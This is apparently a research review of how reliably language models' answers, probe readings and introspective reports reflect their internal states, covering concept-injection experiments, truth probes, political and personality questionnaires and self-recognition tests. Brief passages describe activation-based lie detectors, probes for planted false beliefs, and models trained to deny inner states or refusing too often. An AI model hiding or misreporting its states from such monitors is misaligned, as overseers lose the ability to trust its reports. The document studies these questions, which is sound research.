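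Post-trained models give more extreme log odds in general, which accounts for part of the difference. Wording also mattered, since the shift for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the human share first. Treating these log odds as the model's degree of belief could therefore badly mislead a researcher, even when the log odds rank the texts correctly.

Post-training can also bring a model's answers closer to probe results. Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models. Supervised fine-tuning raised the d′ of Apertus's answers from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. OLMo 2's d′ rose from 0.80 to 3.36. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly. On simpler statements about a wide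 range of facts, most models' answers were already close to the probe results, and post-training changed them less.

Results for a third judgment, whether a hotel review was genuine, were less clear. Probes reached a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, but no model's answers exceeded 0.86, before or after post-training. The base models rated positive reviews more truthful than negative ones. Post-training largely removed this tendency in five of the six models without consistently improving their judgments.

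### Does the model use what a probe finds?

In the authorship test, a simple classifier that counted words did at least as well as the probes. On the chat messages, the classifier's d′ was 1.73, and a probe on the average of the input vectors, before the network had processed them, reached 1.48. The activations contained the information because the text did, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model had worked out who wrote the text. The negated statements are better evidence of unused knowledge, since a probe can't get the city's country from the wording of the sentence about Bokaro.

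Researchers use control tasks to check how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own learning. In the version John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, researchers give every word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's label. If a probe scores 97% on real labels and 90% on random ones, researchers can conclude little about the model from its high score.

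In a related check, Laubrock shuffled the authorship labels, and the probes fell to chance on texts they had not seen. This rules out a leak between training and test texts. The probe could still have combined simple cues that the model never combines, and the word-counting classifier is the more informative control for that possibility.

Neither control shows whether the model uses the information. To find out which activations affect the answer, Laubrock used activation patching, which means recording one model version's activations at certain positions in one layer, putting them into another version, and seeing how the answers change. The table shows the d′ of the Apertus model's answers on textbook summaries after swaps between the base and fine-tuned versions at layer 16 of 32.

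| Version that answers | No swap | Other version's activations for the text | Other version's activations after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

At this depth, swapping the text's activations made almost no difference, while swapping those of the question and answer cue changed the result completely. Fine-tuning had changed how the model used the text to answer the question and, in some cases, how it represented the text. In Apertus, the text's activations carried part of the change at lower layers. For negated statements in OLMo 2, moving only the statement's activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement.

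Patching can itself affect the results. In the table, the base model with swapped activations scored −0.42, well below either original version, so patching is more reliable for locating a difference than for measuring its size.

Another causal test, called steering, pushes the activations along the direction that separates the two classes. Laubrock tried it at the position where the answer forms and compared it with 100 control directions. In 6 of 17 authorship tests, the effect stood out from the controls, and each time a push towards "AI" shifted the model's answer towards "human". As Laubrock acknowledges, the test largely repeats what the answers had shown, because the activations at this position already contain most of the answer. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model reads the direction backwards.

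Laubrock's training experiment gives more independent evidence. Laubrock trained copies of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgments of who wrote a news text. Copies trained on correct labels reached a d′ of 2.18 on the newspaper segments, compared with −0.06 for copies trained on random labels. Probe results on the texts changed little, so the labels had mainly taught the model to use information it already represented.

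On the chat messages, though, the correctly trained copies scored −0.58. Their answers to individual messages correlated closely (0.68) with those of a news-trained probe from the untouched base model, which also gets the chats the wrong way round. Features that indicate AI writing in news can indicate human writing in chats. The probe had detected cues that the answers could come to rely on, but those cues were specific to one genre and did not amount to general knowledge of authorship.

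### Truth probes in other formats

Probes are appealing largely because their results might not depend on the answer format. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that if a model represents truth consistently, the representation should depend on a sentence's meaning, not its form. Probes trained on simple statements transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did less well with "or" on several topics.

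Transfer to conversations is less reliable. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on statements worked quite well on short conversations that end with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier. Training the probes on short conversations didn't fix this. A low reading partway through a long exchange may therefore mean only that the probe doesn't generalize to that format.

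A poor fit between a probe and the answer format can also produce false alarms. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false facts in models and used truth probes to see whether the models represented them as true. On multiple-choice questions and chats, the probes tended to classify the false facts as true even in the base model, where nobody had planted them. The researchers warn that the probes may generalise less well to a new format. Running a probe on a model that should lack the belief is an easy way to catch this problem.

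The task can matter more than the format. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes transferred well between simple factual tasks and poorly to harder ones under all five prompt templates. Still, probes trained on arithmetic usually transferred better to simple facts when the prompt included an instruction, and a general instruction to assess truth helped more than one about arithmetic. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks. When the researchers made each probe use only a few activation values, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones.

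In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, Laubrock found that a probe trained on simple statements about cities and countries ranked false negated statements above true ones. The probe had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the statement contains "not". A probe trained on negated statements separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly, so the models did represent the truth of these statements, but in a direction the first probe had missed.

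Some probes read activations but still depend on a question and its answer format. One lie detector in *Did you lie?* (2026) asks the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at its yes/no answer. Its median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82, and asking about honesty or truthfulness instead gave 0.79. Wording affected this result less than it affected many of the written yes/no answers discussed earlier, although the best wording differed from model to model.

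### Which strings count, and how long they are

Scoring by probability requires choices that a written answer doesn't. One is how to handle length. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token lowers it. A common correction takes the geometric mean:

P_norm(a) = P(a)^(1/n)

where *n* is the number of tokens. In the Volvo example, the figures fit a square root for "Volvo" and a cube root for "BMW Group". The correction lifts "Volvo" from .012 to .110 and "BMW Group" from .001 to .114, so the wrong answer overtakes the right one and K falls from 3/8 to 2/8. Without the correction, long answers are at a disadvantage. With it, answers gain from extra words that are easy to predict, such as "Group" after "BMW".

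Researchers also have to choose which strings count as the answer. Laubrock added up the probabilities of "Mensch" with and without a space in front and accounted for the probability that the word ends there. Otherwise, the total for "Mensch" would also include longer words that begin with it, such as "Menschen". Song and colleagues added "My answer is" after each question, because a chat model may otherwise begin with a polite phrase and give its answer later.

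A researcher also has to decide what to do when a model gives little probability to any of the expected answers. If "True" gets .02 and "False" gets .01, "True" is twice as likely, but the model would write something else 97% of the time. Laubrock left conditions where the expected answers totaled less than 30% out of the main statistical comparisons. Two Gemma 3 base models fell below that threshold on the negated statements, so their low scores may partly reflect a failure to answer in the expected words.

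Researchers can make these choices only if they can see the probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users get the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Reading activations requires even more access, usually to the model's weights.

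## Do models detect injected concepts or just say yes more often?

Researchers usually have no known answer against which to check a model's reports about its inner states. Concept injection provides one, because the researcher chooses which vector to add and in which trials. After Lindsey explained to Claude Opus 4.1 that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, the model detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection, though that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%.

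The added vector might make the model say yes to any question. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, because the bias would be present only during injection. The injection would then shift the criterion, and the usual formula would give a positive d′ even if the model had detected nothing. To test for this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The share of yes answers did not rise.

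The model might also say yes because that is the easiest way to start talking about the concept. Lindsey tested this by letting the model discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Leaving out the explanation of the experiment made much more difference. When the prompt was just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but Lindsey saw signs of introspection in only 2 of 50 answers.

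Other teams have since put the question in different formats, and each format has its own way of producing a right answer without introspection.

| Format | Question | What else could produce a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Did you detect an injected thought? | A general push towards yes |
| Forced choice | Which of these sentences contains it? | Attention drawn to any position that looks odd |
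| Open-ended | What is the thought about? | The injected vector, which makes the concept's name more likely |
| Probabilities | Any of these, scored from logits | The same causes, which a finer measurement also picks up |

### Yes and no in an 8-billion-parameter model

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tried the yes/no question on Llama-3.1-8B. They injected a concept while the model processed a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", then asked whether it had detected a thought there. They measured its answer by subtracting the logit of "NO" from the logit of "YES". Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, a strong preference for no. Against that baseline, detection accuracy reached 97.3% for the strongest injections at layer 0.

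The average shift of +3.19 reduced the odds against yes from about 52 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The difference was still negative, at −0.77, so the 97.3% doesn't mean that the model said yes 97% of the time.

The team then made the same injections and asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The logit difference rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at r = 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average. From layer 8 onwards, though, the average injection pushed answers to both kinds of question slightly towards no.

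Here, d′ can be misleading. If the model chose between yes and no at those odds, it would say yes in 32% of trials with an injection and 2% of trials without one, which gives a d′ of 1.6. That value suggests a decent detector even though the odds of a yes shifted just as far on the question about breathing underwater.

Three of the same researchers, Hahami, Sinha and Jain, later reported the correlation again in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), but they draw opposite conclusions from it in different parts of the paper. In the main text, they reject the yes/no format for small models because the shifts correlate at 0.999 and differ by an average of −0.006 logits. In an appendix, they repeat both numbers but present −0.006 as the average shift on the control question alone, and they conclude that the yes answers reflect real sensitivity to the injection.

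The main text has the better inference, because a correlation ignores the size of the shifts. If the control question always moved a tenth as far as the detection question, r would still be close to 1, but that result would favour introspection. The evidence against introspection is that the two questions moved equally far. In the earlier experiment the control question moved by more than three logits, so −0.006 is almost certainly the difference between the two questions' shifts.

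It is less clear whether the problem affects larger models. Lindsey found no bias toward yes in Claude, but counted written answers, which can hide a shift in the logits. Suppose an injection raises the logit of yes relative to no by 3.2 on every question. If the difference starts at −4, the probability of yes rises from 2% to 31%, but if it starts at −12 because the answer is obviously no, the probability reaches only 0.02%. A control question is therefore a fair test only if the model is about as unsure of its answer as it is of whether a concept was injected.

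### Hands, a cow and another model's thoughts

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, detection claims appeared in 4% to 54% of Qwen's coherent answers and 4% to 32% of Llama's. None appeared in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

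Plain control questions again showed little bias. Qwen normally answered no to 18 of the 20 questions, and under injection only "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" got more than 3% yes among these, at 22.7%. For Llama, the exception was a question about whether snakes have eyelids, at 11.2%. Lederman and Mahowald also applied the logit lens to these questions and found that injections mostly made "no" more likely. This is good evidence against the kind of hidden general push towards yes found in the 8B model.

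Qwen gave more false yes answers when the control questions resembled the real one. In one version, Qwen was told that the researcher would give it the sensation of having hands in half of the trials, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. It said yes 29% of the time at one of the settings where detection worked well. In another version, the question was whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no when nothing was injected, but said yes in 16.3% of its coherent answers when a concept was injected.

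Both figures are below the 54% average for the real question at the same layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some introspection remains at such layers. But if the bias toward yes is as strong for the real question as for the one about hands, it accounts for about half of the yes answers to the real question at that layer.

They also showed Qwen a transcript involving another model and asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into that model. Qwen had no evidence about that model, but it often said yes when its own activations contained an injection. At many layers, it said yes as often as when the question was about itself.

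At some early layers, Qwen answered yes far less often to the question about the other model than to the question about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, the authors took this as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state, but they have since lost confidence in that reading. The transcript made the prompt about the other model much longer, and when they put the question about Qwen itself into an equally long prompt, yes answers also became rare. With a short prompt about another model, yes answers became much more common, though often still less common than for Qwen itself.

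### Which sentence contains the injection?

A general bias towards saying yes wouldn't help a model locate an injection. Hahami and colleagues therefore showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and had the model complete "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". They moved the injection through all ten positions so that a preference for one number could not help. At the best setting, layer 2 with moderate strength, the model was right 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, the model identified the stronger injection in up to 83% of cases, against 50% for guessing.

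The model had usable information about the injection even though it seemed to detect nothing in the yes/no test. But the 88% and 83% come from the best of many settings, and both abilities disappeared when the injection was in deeper layers. When Hahami and colleagues averaged over a wide range of layers and strengths for their fine-tuning paper, the model scored 16.8% on finding the sentence and 44.1% on comparing strengths, which is below chance.

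The first team also traced how the model finds the affected sentence. Attention heads are components that carry information from some positions in a text to others. In a test with five sentences, all 32 heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the affected sentence after an injection at layer 2. The correct sentence number emerged more slowly, and the logit lens showed it as the top choice in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An injection in a deep layer leaves too few layers for this process.

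Training can strengthen the ability. After fine-tuning on examples of the sentence task, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters improved from 9.6% to 60.6% on average. Its average for comparing strengths also rose, from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so this average shows little of the transfer the paper reports, although the trained model reached 100% at its best setting.

This format can show that information about an injection reaches the answer, and roughly how precise that information is. But because the prompt states that there is an injection, the format can't show that the model would have noticed it by itself.

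### Ten positions or none

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by adding a "none" option. The model sees ten labelled words and must give the label of the word that contains an injection or answer "none". The team varied only the labels, using digits, letters or number words, in their usual order or shuffled. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of injections the model located, and the second is the share of clean prompts it correctly answered with "none".

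| Labels | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, in order | 48% / 97% | 72% / 70% | 84% / 93% |
| Letters, in order | 62% / 93% | 46% / 97% | 70% / 100% |
| Words, in order | 65% / 90% | 55% / 93% | 82% / 97% |
| Digits, shuffled | 44% / 90% | 36% / 13% | 62% / 90% |
| Letters, shuffled | 49% / 93% | 30% / 77% | 58% / 97% |
| Words, shuffled | 58% / 73% | 27% / 27% | 39% / 50% |

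All three models beat guessing with every set of labels, but the results depended heavily on the labels. LLaMA located 72% of injections when the labels were digits in order and 27% when they were shuffled words. With shuffled digits, it reported an injection in 26 of the 30 prompts that had no injection.

The test conditions were also favourable. Zou and colleagues searched each model's English vocabulary for the concepts it located best, kept the top 300, and tested the model on 100 of them. They also used strong injections, adding a vector three to six times as long as the original activation.

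The team used activation patching on individual attention heads to find out how the models produce these answers. They identified 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers that influence *whether* the model reports an injection. Copying these heads' output from a run with an injection into a clean run made the model name a position more often, and the reverse swap made it answer "none" more often. One or two "router" heads in a later layer influence *which* position it names.

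The team then set the gate heads' output to match an injection at one position and the router heads' output to match an injection at another. The models named the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's in 3% to 5%. But when the gate heads had their clean values, the models often answered "none" even though the router heads carried the location. A "none" therefore doesn't show that the model lacks information about where the injection is.

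Two controls test simpler explanations. When the concept word replaced one of the ten words in the text, without an injection, the models picked that position at most 11% of the time, so an out-of-place word is not enough to explain the detections. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was 0.8% for Qwen, 6.7% for LLaMA and 0% for Gemma, and the models reported injections no more often than on clean prompts. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the models respond to the vector's meaning, not just to a disturbance.

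The second comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the team chose concepts that were easy to locate but did not select the random vectors. Unselected concepts would make a fairer comparison. Lindsey also found that random vectors can lead a model to report an injection, though less effectively. At a much greater strength, they led Opus 4.1 to report one in 9 of 100 trials.

### An injected concept can cause its own naming

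A model is unlikely to name an injected concept such as "bread" by chance, but it might do so without detecting the injection. Adding a "bread" vector also makes the model more likely to write "bread", so it might begin "The thought is about" and continue with "bread" simply because that is the most probable word. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raised this objection in a 2025 essay. They call it causal bypassing, meaning that the injection causes an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the internal state the report describes. They regard the yes/no part of the test as stronger evidence, because a "bread" vector has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection.

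Lindsey requires the model to claim detection before it names the concept. This excludes answers in which the model infers the concept from text it has already written. However, the model could still detect something unusual, and the vector could then supply the name.

Wrong guesses help to separate these possibilities. If a model had some access to an injection's content, its wrong guesses should be related to the right answer, as "cake" is to "bread". In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, they mostly weren't. Of Qwen3-235B's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Strict grading can't explain this, since the LLM judge had instructions to accept any related concept. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word, because it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word."

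Three further experiments point the same way:

- Lederman and Mahowald put the injected concept's name into the conversation before asking about it. This helped naming more than detection at every layer. At one layer, correct naming rose from 6% to 24%.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
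- They counted how many words came before the guess. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while right ones could take about 43, as if the vector needed time to win out over "apple".

So these models can often detect something unusual without being able to identify it, and many of their right answers probably come from the vector continuing to influence their output.

The results differ when the model chooses from a list of options. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector for a concept into the first part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then removed the vector before asking which of nine concepts had been injected. The model had to answer with a number from a list, and the team shuffled the list five times, so a tendency to write the concept's name could not help. Reading the answer with the logit lens near the end of the network, they recovered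 "programming" in 99.9% of trials, "death" in 89% and "truth" in 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, the answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, compared with 0 for guessing and log₂ 9 = 3.17 for perfect identification.

Information about the content therefore survives after the injection stops. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this doesn't show that the model recognises the content as an injected thought, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. A leftover trace of "death" could make the model more likely to choose the matching option, just as a recent conversation about funerals might. The 1.66 bits also came from one of 24 versions of the prompt, and the model's yes/no detection was at chance in the versions where identification was best.

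### Writing the yes for the model

A researcher can separate naming a concept from deciding to claim a detection by writing the claim for the model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) started the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model continue. In one experiment, Gemma-3-27B named the right concept in 57.7% of these trials, but it claimed a detection in only 39.5% of trials when asked the ordinary question about the same concepts. It must often have been able to name concepts whose injection it would have denied. Causal bypassing can explain all of this naming, so the team, which includes Lindsey, concentrated on detection.

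Gemma never falsely claimed to detect an injection when given the original prompt, one that offered another topic, or one that told it to be sceptical. When the prompt left out the explanation or compared an injection to something on the tip of the tongue, Gemma made some false claims and also missed more real injections. It also made false claims when the question was part of a story or a dialogue between named characters.

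Training affects false claims even more. Before post-training, Gemma claimed a detection in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not show whether a concept had been injected. Supervised fine-tuning did not fix this in OLMo-3.1-32B, which claimed detections 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. The next stage trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. False claims then fell to almost zero, and the model claimed detections 9.8 points more often with an injection than without one. Macar and colleagues repeated this stage with various changes and found that the improvement depended on the contrast between better and worse answers. Shuffling which answer counted as better removed the effect.

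Post-training also teaches models to deny that they have inner states. Weakening this denial raises detection considerably, but also somewhat increases false claims. A "no" can therefore reflect what a model has learned to say about itself as well as what it has detected.

Macar and colleagues traced the decision to a circuit whose default answer is no. They used transcoders, which approximate parts of a network with many simpler units called features. Some features, which they call gates, are active when there is no disturbance and push the model towards "No". Hundreds of thousands of others each respond to particular kinds of disturbance and switch the gates off.

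When the team returned the 200 most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model named the injected concept after a prewritten "Yes" fell less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. When the team copied the gates' activity during an injection into trials without one, the model claimed to detect an injection in up to 25.1% of them. The features that push most strongly towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference, so the model seems to detect an injection by weakening a "No" response rather than strengthening "Yes".

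The circuit counts against one simple version of the yes-bias theory, in which some concept vectors happen to point in a "yes" direction. Reversing such a vector should push the model towards no, but in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two concept vectors triggered detection in both directions.

A broader bias toward saying yes remains possible. Many of the gates are also active when a model gives ordinary negative answers, so switching them off might make it more willing to say yes to other questions, including ones about hands or cows. Nobody has tested whether the gates explain the answers to those questions.

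### From 0.3% to 39.9%

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B the yes/no question after removing the vector, and measured the probability of a yes. It was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document that explained how a language model could have access to its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's study. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

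A lower criterion for saying yes can't explain this by itself. Treated as rates of yes answers, the first two figures give a d′ of 0.13. If the document had only lowered the criterion, d′ would have stayed at 0.13, and a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would have come with a hit rate of about 1.1%. Instead, d′ rose to about 2.2.

The remaining possibility is that injection affects the criterion, as it did in the 8B model. Injection moved the answers to obvious questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. It moved the answers to questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts these moved more than the answer to the question about injection. The 39-point rise is larger than any of these shifts, but injection clearly shifts uncertain answers, much as it did for the questions about hands in the larger Qwen model.

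The effect of the document also depends on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered the average accuracy on trials with and without an injection from 75.2% to 37.9%. A score below 50% means the model said yes more often without an injection than with one, in this case by about 24 percentage points. The model's answers still depended on whether there was an injection, but the document had reversed the relationship. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose to 88.6% with the document.

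Telling the model less sometimes worked better. When the prompt said only that a researcher might make a concept "more salient", without saying how, Qwen-32B scored between 68% and 84%, doing best when the extra document was meaningless filler. However, this question is easier for the model to answer without introspection, because an injected concept is more prominent in its processing.

The signal was stronger inside the network than in the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts in layers 21 to 42 of 64. When they read the layers with the logit lens, the difference between trials with and without an injection appeared around layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection. The last two or three layers then reduced it sharply. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in their larger models. Even in trials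 where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal.

These measurements can't show what the internal difference represents. A high probability of "yes" in layer 60 could come from a representation of the injection or from anything else that makes "yes" a more likely answer to that question.

### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd

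A model that passes every test so far says yes only when there is an injection, resists the control questions and locates the right sentence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such a model may still know nothing about its internal states as such. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so accuracy can't show which one the model is reporting.

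The study therefore also includes a condition called "gaslight", in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. A model that monitors its own states should be able to distinguish this from an injection. The four open models often reported an injection in the gaslight trials, even when the instructions explained the difference.

A result from *Latent Introspection* fits this account. Some prompts falsely told the model that researchers had fine-tuned its weights, when they had actually added a vector to its activations. With the added document, Qwen-32B scored 84% under the false description and 70% under the true one. The model could detect a change but apparently could not identify what kind of change it was.

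Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an unusual activation can be the first step of introspection, as Lindsey defines it, rather than an alternative to it. Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, doesn't rely on the model reading its own output, and comes from an internal representation of that state. Zou and colleagues cite the separation between gate and router heads as evidence that the model doesn't translate the unusual activation directly into an answer.

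The disagreement is partly about what counts as self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a second-order process, one that represents the model's own representations. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. The rule could be very accurate, and its output would depend on the internal state, but few people would call it self-knowledge. Gate and router heads make the real mechanism more complicated than this rule, but they don't settle the question. A device that only detects anomalies would also need one part to decide whether to raise an alarm and another to say where the anomaly is.

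## Do reports of values, traits and behaviour survive a change of format?

Researchers have no known correct answer for a model's opinion on taxing the rich or its tendency to worry, as they do for a concept they inject. They can only check whether the model's answers agree across formats, and whether any of them match what it does.

### Political questions

Respondents to the Political Compass Test agree or disagree, strongly or not, with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". There is no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that gave the test to language models and found that 10 of them pressed the models to pick an option. They also tested ten models without that pressure. Four gave no usable answers, and the most compliant model answered only 76% of the propositions. In a sample of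 the unusable answers, 63% contained arguments for both sides.

The team then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 usually agreed in multiple choice but usually disagreed in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition changed the other way.

If the models had no views and answered at random, some answers should have moved from disagreement to agreement. Changes in only one direction look more like a shift in how readily the models agree. That shift could also explain why the free-text answers appeared more right-wing and more libertarian, because disagreeing with a left-wing statement counts as a move to the right and disagreeing with an authoritarian one counts as a move towards liberty. The apparent change in politics may therefore only reflect how the propositions are worded.

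Small changes to the multiple-choice question also changed the scores. GPT-3.5's economic score was −1.5 when the prompt asked how it "perceives" a proposition and −3.2 when asked to state its opinion. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed the test's secret scoring formula, in which moving one economic answer from one extreme to the other changes the score by 1.11 points on average. Two such changes are enough to produce the whole difference.

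*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the propositions with 4,600 social media posts by politicians from 23 countries. For each post, a model answers five differently worded multiple-choice questions about whether it supports the post's position, writes a reply, and writes a comment for reposting it. A second model classifies the written answers. At least four of Gemma-3-12B's five multiple-choice answers agreed on 73% of 2,000 posts. For those posts, the multiple-choice answer matched the reply in 60% of cases and the comment in 55%, and all three matched in 49%. The paper also labels a figure of 76% as agreement between multiple choice and comments, but this is probably the agreement between replies and comments. If so, switching from multiple choice to writing produced more disagreement than switching from a reply to a comment.

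Two annotators examined the 90 answers involved in 30 of the disagreements and found that the classifier had mislabelled only three. Twenty-two answers expressed a weak or qualified stance, and seven gave a judgement of a person or group instead of the proposal. Nine cited a lack of information, and five, all multiple choice, were refusals. So in some cases the model seems to have answered a different question in each format rather than changed its stance on the same one.

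Models' political leanings can also look different when they vote on concrete decisions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared eight leading models' answers to a Swiss election questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but the majority agreed most with the centre on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes (correlation −0.25), though with only eight models the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The votes are also still answers to questions, with two options instead of the questionnaire's four.

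Two models had an extreme threshold. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral Large on 83%. Each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler attributes the no votes to an aversion to change, but a preference for the word "no" would produce the same votes.

Some comparisons find agreement between formats. *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Moore and colleagues in which models' values were relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

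### Personality and reversed items

Personality questionnaires have a standard way to detect a bias towards agreeing. A scale for neuroticism includes forward items, such as "I worry about things", and reversed items, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate trait from bias in 56 models. If *F* is the average answer to forward items, *R* the average answer to reversed items, and *m* the midpoint of the scale, then

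trait = m + ½ (F − R)

bias = ½ (F + R) − m

Huang used the same arithmetic to separate stance from pull in moral dilemmas. If a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.8 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5, its neuroticism score is 3.2, close to neutral, and its bias is +1.0. Using only the forward items would give a neuroticism score of 4.2, and using only the reversed items would give 2.2.

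In people, the two averages move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.82 for neuroticism among 20,993 respondents, but among the models the correlation was +0.68. Across five personality traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models answered every item with the same number.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they would also be high if developers had trained every model to have the same stable personality. But the models' trait scores cluster near the midpoint of the scale, where models without the trait would also score.

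The bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average when nearly all the items pointed the same way, and at about zero when half were reversed. Neither flipping the order of the answer options nor reading the answers from logits instead of text removed this pattern. The bias was smaller in proprietary models, but Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still gave noticeably different profiles on forward and reversed items.

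Meyer and colleagues found the same problem in tasks that measure behaviour. In a choice between lotteries, a model biased towards the label "B" will appear risk-seeking if the riskier lottery is always B. Results from a questionnaire and a task could therefore agree because both reflect the same bias, or disagree because their biases differ.

Other researchers have compared self-reports with choices in realistic scenarios. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built its scenarios from the questionnaire statements themselves, yet the self-reports of 25 models often failed to predict how the models ranked on the same trait in the scenarios. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the correlation between stated values and choices was 0.3 for models and only 0.4 for people, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that a model has no values.

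Questionnaires designed for humans may cover the wrong things for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) therefore introduced 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested detail. For responsiveness, one of the resulting traits, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with an LLM judge's ratings of the models' behaviour but at 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples. With only 25 models, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to just over 0.5, so the difference between the two correlations is suggestive but could be due to chance.

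### Did you write this?

A model's answer about whether it wrote a text can be checked. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering no would score 90%. The models did worse, averaging 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words.

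Scores below 90% are weak evidence that a model can't recognise its own writing, because they also depend on how readily it claims a text, which clearly differed between models. GPT-5 almost never claimed a text, and in one case it reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts. However, when the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they did no better than chance, and at least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model.

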